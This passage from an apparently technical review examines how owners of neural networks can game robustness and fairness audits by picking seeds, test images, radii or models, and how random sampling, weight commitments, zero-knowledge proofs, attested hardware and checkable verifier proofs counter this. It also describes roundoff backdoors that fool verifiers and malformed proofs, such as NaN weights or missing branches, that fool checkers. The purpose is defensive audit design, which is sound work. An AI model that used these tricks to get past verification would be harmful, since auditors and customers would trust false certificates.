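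To stop seed shopping, the owner has to prove both that the calculation was done correctly and that the seed is tied to a beacon value or to the auditor's share. *VDDP* (2025) explains that the ordinary soundness of a proof of the calculation doesn't imply that the noise has the right distribution. Soundness guarantees only that some valid private input exists, and a seed that the owner picked from 1,000 candidates is still valid.

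No published system appears to do all of this for randomised smoothing. It would have to prove 100,000 runs of the network for each image and the conversion of the seed into noise. The closest attempt may be *Probabilistic Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Network Robustness*, a thesis from Emory University. It combines verifiable randomness with zero-knowledge proofs, but its experiments use only small networks on synthetic data. *Certified but Private* (2026) avoids the problem by proving the bounds computed by CROWN, which need no random noise.

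## Certificates when the model owner picks the test points and runs the tools

A model owner who cannot influence a certifier's random numbers can still choose which inputs to certify. Suppose a classifier is robust on 6,000 of 10,000 test images. The owner runs the verifier on all of them in private, picks 500 of the 6,000 and submits only those. The certificate then shows robustness on 100% of 500 images. Every verdict is true, and an auditor who repeats the 500 runs will get the same results. If the owner had drawn the 500 images at random, the chance of all of them passing would have been below $10^{-110}$.

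Test points can be selected without any intent to deceive. *Certified but Private* tested its proof system, PANDA, only on images that CROWN had already certified, and PANDA succeeded on all of them. This is a sensible way to measure the proofs' overhead, but the 100% success rate doesn't measure the networks' robustness.

### Other ways to raise the score

A network that is robust at one radius is also robust at every smaller one, so shrinking the radius can only raise the certified share. A greyscale image with 256 levels has steps of 1/255, or about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. A ball of radius 0.001 around such an image contains no other image that the file format can store, so a certificate at that radius holds for almost any network.

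The units of the radius matter as well. Many networks take standardised pixels, which have been divided by their standard deviation. For MNIST this is about 0.31, so a radius of 0.1 in standardised units lets each pixel change by only 0.03. A Euclidean radius of 0.1 is smaller still, since changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 moves an image a distance of 2.8.

An owner can also prove a weaker property. PANDA's basic claim compares the predicted class $c$ with a single rival $t$:

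$$f_t(x) \le f_c(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the ball}.$$

A digit classifier needs nine such claims per image. The owner could prove that the network never classifies a 7 as a 0 and leave out the harder claim about a 1. Because $c$ is the predicted class, all nine claims also hold for an image that the network gives the same wrong label throughout the ball.

An owner can also inflate the certified share by leaving out timeouts. Suppose a verifier proves robustness for 600 of 1,000 images, finds counterexamples for 50 and runs out of time on 350. The certified share is 60%, but without the timeouts it becomes 600 out of 650, or 92%. The share that is actually robust could be anywhere from 60% to 95%. CROWN on its own can't reliably find counterexamples, so an owner who counts only the images CROWN decides can report 100% for any network on which it certifies at least one image.

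Some verdicts may also be false if the owner runs an old release of a tool with a known bug, such as the one in average pooling.

Finally, if the auditor announces the test images in advance, the owner could apply provable training to those images and neglect the rest. Zhou and colleagues' method for planting hidden counterexamples shows how much training can achieve at a few chosen points.

### Evidence from fairness audits

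Most research on owners who manipulate audits concerns fairness. A common measure, demographic parity, compares how often a classifier makes a favourable decision for two groups, such as men and women. The difference between the two rates measures the classifier's unfairness.

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, considered a company whose unfair classifier has drawn complaints. The company responds with a short list of if-then rules that supposedly explains the decisions. Their program, LaundryML, searches for lists that minimise

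$$(1 - \beta) \cdot \text{disagreement} + \beta \cdot \text{unfairness} + \lambda K.$$

Disagreement is the share of people for whom the rules and the classifier decide differently, $K$ is the number of rules, and $\beta$ sets how much weight the search gives to looking fair. For each of two datasets, the researchers tried 12 settings and generated 50 rule lists per setting. They kept the lists that were at most half as unfair as the classifier and chose the one that agreed with it most often.

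| Data | Classifier's unfairness | Rule list's unfairness | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, from the 1994 US census | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Reoffending, from Florida records | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

A tool that ranks attributes by influence placed gender second for the income classifier but last for the rule list. LaundryML can also answer individual complaints. For each of 2,634 rejected women, it found a rule list that gave the same rejection and showed no unfairness among similar people.

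The reoffending result is less convincing, because an auditor who compared the rules with the classifier's decisions would find that they disagree in about a quarter of cases. The rules also tended to fit slightly worse for people outside the group that had complained. But Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that such explanations can work beyond the original group and even for other classifiers, which makes them harder to detect.

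In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024), the owner answers every query truthfully. The auditor knows what type of model the owner uses but not the model itself. After the audit, the owner may switch to any other model of that type that gives the same answers to the audited queries. The researchers measured how much demographic parity could differ between two such models. The signed gap between the groups runs from −1 to 1, so the difference can be at most 2. If the type is flexible enough to fit any set of labels, the largest difference is

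$$2 - (\text{share of group 1 queried} + \text{share of group 2 queried}).$$

An auditor who queries 10% of each group therefore still allows a difference of 1.8. The formula depends on how many people the auditor picks from each group but not on which ones, so no choice of queries does better than random sampling.

The experiments covered 500 settings of four kinds of classifier on three datasets of 395 to 22,268 people. Each audit queried 10% of the data. On two of the datasets, the most flexible classifiers came close to the theoretical limit. Using the version that was hardest to audit instead of the most accurate one reduced accuracy by less than 1%, except for two kinds of classifier on the smallest dataset. But on the two larger datasets, the most accurate versions were easy to audit, so an owner who isn't trying to evade an audit will usually choose a version that is easy to audit.

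The owner may also lie. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculate that two false answers can hide a disparity of 0.01 in an audit of 400 people, because with 200 people in each group, each changed answer moves that group's rate by 0.005. As a real example of tailoring results to an audit, they cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then ran the same searches and deleted what they returned.

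### How much of this applies to robustness

The 2024 result assumes that the auditor can only query the model. A verifier reads the weights, and its verdict covers every point in a ball around the test point. If the auditor keeps a hash of the weights file, the owner can't later switch to a different network that gives the same answers at the test points. One robustness verdict is therefore much stronger evidence than one answer in a fairness audit. But a tally of verdicts has the same weakness as a tally of answers, because 500 certified balls put almost no limit on what a flexible network does around other images.

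The parallel with fairwashing is looser, because LaundryML gives the auditor a simpler stand-in for the classifier. This is more like submitting a different network for verification than choosing favourable images.

Individual fairness, unlike demographic parity, carries over almost directly. It requires that similar people get the same decision whatever their gender, race or other sensitive attribute. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) reduces it to local robustness. To certify a loan decision with respect to gender, it holds gender fixed at "male" and computes the radius within which the other details can vary without changing the decision. It then does the same for "female" and reports the smaller radius. This guarantees fairness only if the decision is the same in both cases. An owner who chooses which applicants to certify can make the result look better, just as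 an owner who chooses images can.

### Letting the auditor draw the images

If the network fails on a share $p$ of the images, the probability that $n$ random images include at least one failure is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

For $p = 0.01$ and $n = 300$, this is 95.1%. The table gives the number of images needed for other cases.

| Share of images that fail | For a 95% chance of a failure | For a 99% chance |
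|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6 | 10 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Testing six random images would usually expose the network that passed on 500 chosen ones. Ruling out rare failures requires more images and takes much longer. With the limit of six minutes per image that Jia and Rinard gave MIPVerify, 300 images take at most 30 hours on one machine, but 2,995 can take more than 12 days.

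The auditor has to decide in advance that a timeout counts as a failure. The auditor should also collect the images independently, since an owner who supplies the pool of 10,000 can fill it with images that pass. As with seeds, the owner can also improve the odds by resubmitting. A network that fails on 1% of images has a 4.9% chance of passing a 300-image check, so an owner who submits 20 slightly different versions has a 63% chance of at least one pass. Random test images also won't reveal a backdoor whose trigger doesn't occur in the pool.

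If the owner runs the model and only reports answers, the auditor may want to hide which points count. The 2026 paper by Godinot and colleagues proposes a protocol for this, R²esPIR:

1. The owner and the auditor agree on a large set of inputs.
2. The owner labels all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest of the answers, which prevents later changes.
3. The auditor retrieves a random sample of the answers with a technique called private information retrieval, which keeps the owner from learning which ones.

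An owner who wants to pass reliably then has to falsify answers across the whole set. The auditor also includes some inputs whose true answers they already know, for instance from using the public service as an ordinary customer. In a simulated audit for racial bias, including 50 of these inputs raised the probability of catching the owner from 68% to 90%. In another, where the smaller group made up 8% of the data, the probability rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

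Retrieving an answer from a small database takes about a millisecond, so most of the time is spent labelling the extra inputs. Labelling is quick for ordinary predictions but not for robustness verdicts, because verifying 10,000 images at up to six minutes each could take almost 42 days on one machine.

### Committing to the weights before the draw

As with random seeds, the owner should commit to the weights before the auditor draws the images. This takes almost no effort and stops the owner from training on the chosen images or substituting a more robust network after seeing them. It doesn't stop the owner from training beforehand on a public test set such as MNIST's, so the auditor needs images that the owner hasn't seen.

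A certificate for a committed network doesn't ensure that customers get that network. Yadav and colleagues worry about companies that use different models for different customers, so every prediction in their system comes with a proof that the committed weights produced it.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of an evaluation

An auditor who receives the weights can run the verifier. If the owner keeps the weights secret, a zero-knowledge proof can link a result to a commitment to those weights. Systems differ in what the owner proves.

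South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, prove that a network with fixed, private weights reaches a stated accuracy or fairness score on public inputs. They demonstrate the method on several real models, and the computation needed varies by model. A customer can check the score instead of trusting the owner's report, but the score covers only the listed inputs, not the balls around them, and the owner may have chosen those inputs.

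FairProof gives each customer a certificate for their own data, so the owner does not choose the test point. A ReLU network divides the input space into flat-sided regions and is linear within each one. The certifier starts in the customer's region and moves outward through the nearest sides until it reaches one where the decision changes. It uses the distance to the infinite plane containing each side, which is easier to prove than the exact distance to the side and never larger, so the reported radius is safe. The method scales poorly because the preparation covers every region, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The networks in the experiments had at most ten hidden neurons.

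PANDA handles much larger networks because it proves bounds instead of exploring regions. The owner first runs CROWN in the ordinary way, then proves only that the results are valid. For a smooth S-shaped function such as tanh, CROWN needs a straight line that stays above the curve over an interval. The proof only has to check the line at the two ends of the interval and at the two points where the curve has the same slope as the line, and doesn't have to show how CROWN found it. If the line is above the curve at all four points, it is above the curve throughout the interval.

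The table compares the cost of one certificate. The PANDA figures are for MNIST networks with 2.9 million parameters.

| System and network | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof, German credit data | 70 s | seconds | 43.5 KB |
| PANDA, ReLU | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB |
| PANDA, tanh | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB |

CROWN takes 0.44 seconds on the ReLU network, so the proof makes certification about 500 times slower. The timed version of PANDA leaves out the steps that keep the weights secret. The researchers expect those steps to increase the proving time by a small constant factor.

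PANDA proves robustness for a version of the network with whole-number weights, not for the floating-point network that customers use. In the tests, the two versions gave similar bounds on ordinary networks, but no theorem limits the difference. A hostile owner could try to enlarge that difference, much as Murray enlarged rounding errors by changing biases. According to *Certified but Private*, a rival system, Azkaban, accounts for the difference in its proofs but is slower and produces larger proofs.

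A proof that the owner did a computation correctly doesn't show that the owner chose the inputs fairly. The owner in the first example could attach a valid PANDA proof to each of the 500 selected images. The proofs become useful for an audit when the parties combine them with the other two remedies:

1. The owner commits to the weights.
2. The auditor draws 300 images and sets the radius and the property.
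3. The owner supplies a proof for every image, and a missing proof counts as a failure.

For the larger ReLU network, this would take the owner about 19 hours on one processor core and the auditor about 48 minutes, and the proofs would take up 5.1 GB. The third rule can penalize honest owners, because CROWN's bounds are sometimes too loose to certify a robust image. Without the rule, an owner could blame loose bounds for the failure to certify every image that has a counterexample.

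*FairZK* (2025) uses no test points, so the owner can't pick favourable individuals. It proves a bound on unfairness from the model's weights and aggregate information about the inputs. The auditor must still check that this information is correct. The proof took 343 seconds for a model with 47 million parameters. *Certified but Private* describes the bounds from this kind of method as weaker.

### Attested hardware

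*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the evaluation in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. The hardware signs a statement identifying the program it ran, so an auditor can check the result without seeing the model. Confidential test data also stays hidden from the model's owner.

For a robustness check, the signed statement could identify the exact release of the verifier, the time limit and the property file. This would prevent an owner from secretly using an outdated tool. The environment runs ordinary software, so it should need far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof and could run both CROWN and a complete verifier. But if the roundoff backdoor fools MIPVerify on an ordinary computer, it will also do so in this environment, and the hardware will sign the false verdict.

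The auditor also has to trust the hardware manufacturer. The owner may have physical control of the machine, and *Attestable Audits* cites BadRAM, a practical attack on such environments that makes two memory addresses refer to the same location. Like a zero-knowledge proof, the signature doesn't show who chose the images.

### Who runs the checks today

In EASA's aviation project, the manufacturer helped check the technology. The ISO/IEC standard on formal methods doesn't by itself require anyone to use them.

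Godinot and colleagues (2024) name the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act among the laws that increasingly require outside assessment of high-risk systems, but add that these laws offer little to verify compliance in practice. No rule appears to require a neural network verifier's verdict yet. A model owner who publishes one usually does so voluntarily, and can choose the images, the radius and the tool unless a customer insists on other terms.

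## Verdicts with proofs that someone else can check

Attested hardware can show which verifier produced a verdict, but not that the verdict is correct. An auditor who reruns a faulty verifier gets the same wrong answer, and a second verifier may share the fault. A verifier can instead return each verdict with evidence that a much simpler program can check.

Anyone can check a "falsified" verdict by running the network on the counterexample, but most tools give no proof with a "verified" verdict. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer object to this in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (NeurIPS 2025), because verifiers have more than 20,000 lines of code and bugs are inevitable. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), proving a whole verifier correct is usually infeasible because developers optimise it for speed. If every verdict comes with a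 proof, only the proof checker has to be correct.

Proofs of a "verified" verdict are much longer than counterexamples. A counterexample for one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks is just five numbers. Nobody knows how to write a comparably short proof for every true claim, and a method for doing so would settle whether NP equals coNP, a major open problem in complexity theory.

### Contradictions from weighted sums

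The building block of these proofs is a way to show that a set of linear constraints has no solution. Take two constraints:

$$x - y \ge 1, \qquad 2y - 2x \ge -1.$$

Doubling the first constraint and adding the second cancels both variables and leaves $0 \ge 1$, so no $x$ and $y$ can satisfy both. The weights 2 and 1 are the entire proof, and anyone can check them without knowing how the solver found them.

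Farkas' lemma guarantees that if a system of linear constraints has no solution, some choice of weights combines the constraints into a contradiction. If the system does have a solution, no weights can produce a contradiction, because the solution satisfies every constraint and therefore any valid weighted sum of them. An auditor relies on this second fact when checking a proof from an untrustworthy source.

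Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, adapted the lemma to neural networks. They collect all the network's variables in a list $V$, with equations $AV = 0$ and bounds $l \le V \le u$. Either some $V$ satisfies everything, or there are weights $w$ for which

$$w^{\mathsf T} A V < 0 \quad \text{for every } V \text{ within the bounds}.$$

The equations require this sum to be 0, so such weights prove that no solution exists.

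ReLUs aren't linear, so the verifier splits them into "on" and "off" cases, and the proof becomes a tree with one contradiction at each leaf. In Isac and colleagues' example, $x_1$ lies between 2 and 3 and $x_2$ between −1 and 1. The first neuron has the input $b_1 = x_1 - x_2$ and the output $f_1 = \max(b_1, 0)$. The second has the input $b_2 = -2f_1$, and its output $\max(b_2, 0)$ is the network's output. The claim is that this output never lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Three leaves are enough:

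1. First neuron off. Then $x_1 - x_2$ would have to be at most 0, but it is at least $2 - 1 = 1$.
2. First neuron on, second off. The output is 0, but a counterexample needs at least 0.25.
3. Both neurons on. The equations include $x_1 - x_2 - b_1 = 0$, $-2f_1 - b_2 = 0$ and $b_1 - f_1 = 0$. Weights of −2, 1 and −2 combine them into $-2x_1 + 2x_2 - b_2 = 0$. Since $b_2$ can't be negative here, the left side is at most $-4 + 2 - 0 = -2$, so it can never be 0.

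The checker first confirms that the top of the tree matches the network and the property. It then walks down the tree, checking that each split covers both cases of a ReLU in the network and that the weights at each leaf give a contradiction. These checks require no search or division.

Real verifiers also tighten bounds thousands of times during a run. Storing a separate proof of every step would take too much memory, so Isac and colleagues keep only one set of weights for each variable's current lower bound and another for its current upper bound. Some steps rely on the ReLU itself. For example, if a neuron's output is at most 5, its input is also at most 5, but this can't be derived from a weighted sum of the equations. The proof records each such step as a lemma with the rule that justifies it, and the checker accepts only rules from a list agreed in advance.

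### Marabou's record

Isac and colleagues built this into Marabou and tried it on 45 ACAS Xu networks with four properties each. Marabou returned "unsat" for 113 of the 180 queries. The proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, about 13,000 each. The checker rejected 77 leaves and fully accepted 97 of the 113 proofs (86%).

Isac and colleagues gave the 77 rejected leaves to cvc5, a general logic solver that doesn't round. It took under 20 seconds to show that each one was contradictory. Marabou's verdicts were therefore right, though some of its proofs were wrong, probably because of rounding. Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average. Checking them took 66.5% less time on average than solving the queries.

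The leaf failure rate was only about one in 19,000, but these networks weren't built to fool a verifier. In one that was, the trigger may lie entirely within a single leaf, so a proof with even one unchecked leaf can't rule out a backdoor. *PICID* (2025) describes a later version of Marabou that tests each set of weights before writing it into the proof, and marks a case that fails as "delegated" to an outside solver. An auditor also has to count a delegated case as unproved until that solver has returned a result.

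The proofs are also large. If each leaf stored one 64-bit number for each of the roughly 300 equations in an ACAS Xu network, the average proof would take up about 30 megabytes, not counting lemmas. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes how to remove learned facts that the final contradiction doesn't need. Its best algorithm cut proof size by 37% to 82% on average, and checking time by 30% to 88%. The runtime overhead was 7% to 20%.

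The biggest weakness of the 2022 system was the limited coverage of its proofs. Marabou simplified the problem before it began recording the proof, so an error in that preprocessing wouldn't show up in the proof tree. MIPVerify lost a neuron of the roundoff switch at a similar early stage. Isac and colleagues also switched off the bound-tightening components that couldn't yet produce proofs, and they left smooth functions such as tanh for later work. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) still lists proof production as compatible with only some of the tool's features.

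### Proofs about a smaller network

Proving a property for a smaller network can shorten the proof. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this with Marabou and CORA, which can merge neurons whose values lie in similar ranges.

In the paper's example, three hidden neurons have outputs in the ranges $[0, 0]$, $[0, 0]$ and $[0.09, 0.11]$, and their weights into the output neuron are 1, 1 and −5. Together they contribute between −0.55 and −0.45. CORA deletes all three and adds an unknown value from that interval to the output neuron's input. The smaller network can produce every output that the original can, and possibly more, so if it has no counterexample, neither does the original.

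The submitter has to prove that the smaller network satisfies the property and that it covers the original. Without the second proof, a hostile submitter could prove the property for a harmless network unrelated to the one on sale. The checker needs the original network, the property and the smaller network to check the second proof. It can then confirm the deleted rows and the intervals with exact arithmetic.

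If the smaller network is too crude, the verifier may find a counterexample that doesn't work on the original. It then restores some detail and tries again. It starts writing proofs only once a smaller network has passed. Elboher and colleagues expect this to save a lot of space, but they haven't yet implemented or measured the method.

### A checker with its own proof

Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic. It is far simpler than the rest of the tool, but an auditor who used it would still be trusting code from the same program.

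*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a separate checker written in Imandra, a programming language that is also a system for proving theorems about programs. The checker computes in exact fractions and checks the splits and lemmas as well as the leaves. In that version, the researchers had proved only the checker's core correct. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) reports a full proof of certificate correctness.

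A slowdown of about 2,000 times would be unacceptable inside a verifier's search loop, but an audit needs each proof checked only once. At 106 seconds each, checking the proofs for a random sample of 300 images would take about nine hours. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* suggests writing the same checking algorithm in several languages so users can choose between speed and precision. A developer could then use the fast version for daily work, and an auditor could use the exact one.

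### Proving the rules instead of the verdicts

A certificate of this kind covers one verdict, but developers can also cover many verdicts by proving that the rules a verifier uses to compute its bounds are sound. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* presents ProveSound, a procedure that automates such proofs.

Consider the rule for a ReLU that is always on: if the input $p$ lies between $l$ and $u$, and $l$ isn't negative, then the output $c$ lies between $l$ and $u$ too. ProveSound asks a logic solver whether any numbers break the rule:

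$$l \le p \le u, \quad l \ge 0, \quad c = \max(p, 0), \quad \text{and either } c < l \text{ or } c > u.$$

No such numbers exist, so the rule is sound. The question involves only one neuron and its input, so the answer applies to every always-on ReLU in a network of any depth. A weighted sum is harder because it has one input for each neuron in the previous layer, so the proof covers layers only up to a chosen width. The researchers tried widths of up to 8,192 neurons, which allow over 64 million parameters in a layer.

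Precise bound propagation also contains a loop, which rewrites each bound in terms of earlier and earlier layers. ProveSound can't determine in advance how many times the loop will run. The developer therefore supplies an invariant, a statement that should stay true after every pass, and ProveSound checks that it does. If the invariant is too weak, ProveSound may fail to verify a sound rule.

This is useful when developers modify a published method to make it faster, because the original pen-and-paper proof doesn't cover the changes. One tested variant stops the rewriting after two layers, and another reuses bounds it computed earlier.

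But the proof covers only the ConstraintFlow version of a rule, not the code that a verifier runs. The researchers considered checking libraries such as auto_LiRPA directly and concluded that existing program verifiers are unsuitable for such large and intricate code. As the bug in average pooling shows, a rule for averaging numbers can be sound while the library applies it to the wrong numbers. The solver also works with real numbers, so its proof doesn't cover rounding in either the verifier or the network. A verifier with sound bounding rules can still misread the property file or lose a subproblem during branch and bound. A proof for the individual verdict can catch a lost subproblem, because a branch of the tree will be missing.

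### A submitter who wants a false proof accepted

Suppose the submitter of the network with the roundoff switch also supplies a proof that it is robust. The claim is false, so the region contains a counterexample. Each ReLU is either on or off for that input, so the input falls in a leaf of any complete tree. It satisfies the constraints at that leaf, so no weighted combination of them can produce a contradiction. A checker that uses exact fractions will therefore reject the proof, whatever weights the submitter supplies for that leaf.

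In exact arithmetic, the switch's $\omega - \omega + 1$ equals 1, so the neuron that the solver lost stays on. A floating-point checker might lose the 1 as the solver did, but the size of $\omega$ makes no difference to an exact checker, which reads every floating-point weight as an exact fraction. This prediction rests on Farkas' lemma, because Desmartin and colleagues didn't test their checker on a backdoored network. It also assumes that the tree starts from the submitted network, not a preprocessed version, and that the checker builds the equations itself. If the checker took them from a verifier that encodes pooling layers incorrectly, it would confirm a correct proof about the wrong network.

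A submitter who writes the proof can also attack the checker with a malformed one:

- It can leave out a branch. The small network in the example above outputs 0 for every permitted input, so the claim that it never outputs 0 is as false as possible. A tree containing only the case "first neuron off" still has a valid contradiction at its only leaf.
- It can start from a smaller region or a different network. The checker has to compare the top of the tree with the auditor's own files.
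- It can justify two lemmas by each other, so that neither has any real support.
- It can use the special value "not a number" as a weight. In floating-point arithmetic, every ordinary "less than" or "greater than" comparison with this value comes out false, so a checker that rejects a leaf only if the sum can reach 0 or more would accept it. Exact fractions have no such value.
- It can contain billions of leaves, or fractions with millions of digits, until the checker runs out of memory. The auditor should count this as a failed proof.

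A formal soundness proof is especially valuable here because it covers every certificate the checker could receive, including ones nobody thought to test. It doesn't cover separate code that reads the files or guarantee that the checker will finish.

Networks that detect where they run can pass even a perfect checker. If a detector's total is 2 in exact arithmetic, a valid proof can show that the backdoor is off, even though it is on when a customer's machine adds from left to right. Murray's altered biases exploited the same difference between exact arithmetic and the machine's arithmetic.

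Proofs could in principle take this rounding into account. Elboher and colleagues represent a merged neuron's effect as an unknown term within an interval, and a verifier could add a similar term to every neuron, with an interval wide enough to cover its largest possible rounding error. The constraints would remain linear, so Farkas' lemma would still apply. A network with the order detector would then have no valid proof of robustness, but robustness would also become harder to prove for networks that weren't built to fool a verifier.

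Exact checking doesn't help if the claim is true but too narrow, either because the trigger lies outside the region it covers or because the submitter picked the test points. The checker also has to read the weights, so an owner who keeps them secret would need a zero-knowledge proof instead.

### Making proofs compulsory

The organisers of VNN-COMP want to eventually require a proof with every "unsat" answer. SobolBox, which samples inputs and proves nothing, would then get no credit for its "unsat" answers.

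Many honest tools would also lose points. In 2025, Elboher and colleagues wrote that most verifiers still produced no formal proofs, and that producing them forces a verifier to switch off some optimisations. The contest would also need a common proof format. Alethe, a format that general logic solvers use, could be a starting point, since *PICID* translates Marabou's proofs into it.

The organisers would also need time to check the proofs. If each check took 100 seconds, checking the 1,982 "verified" answers that α,β-CROWN gave in the regular track in 2026 would take about 55 hours on one machine. Proofs about larger networks could take far longer to check, because the number of leaves can double with each additional ReLU the verifier has to split.
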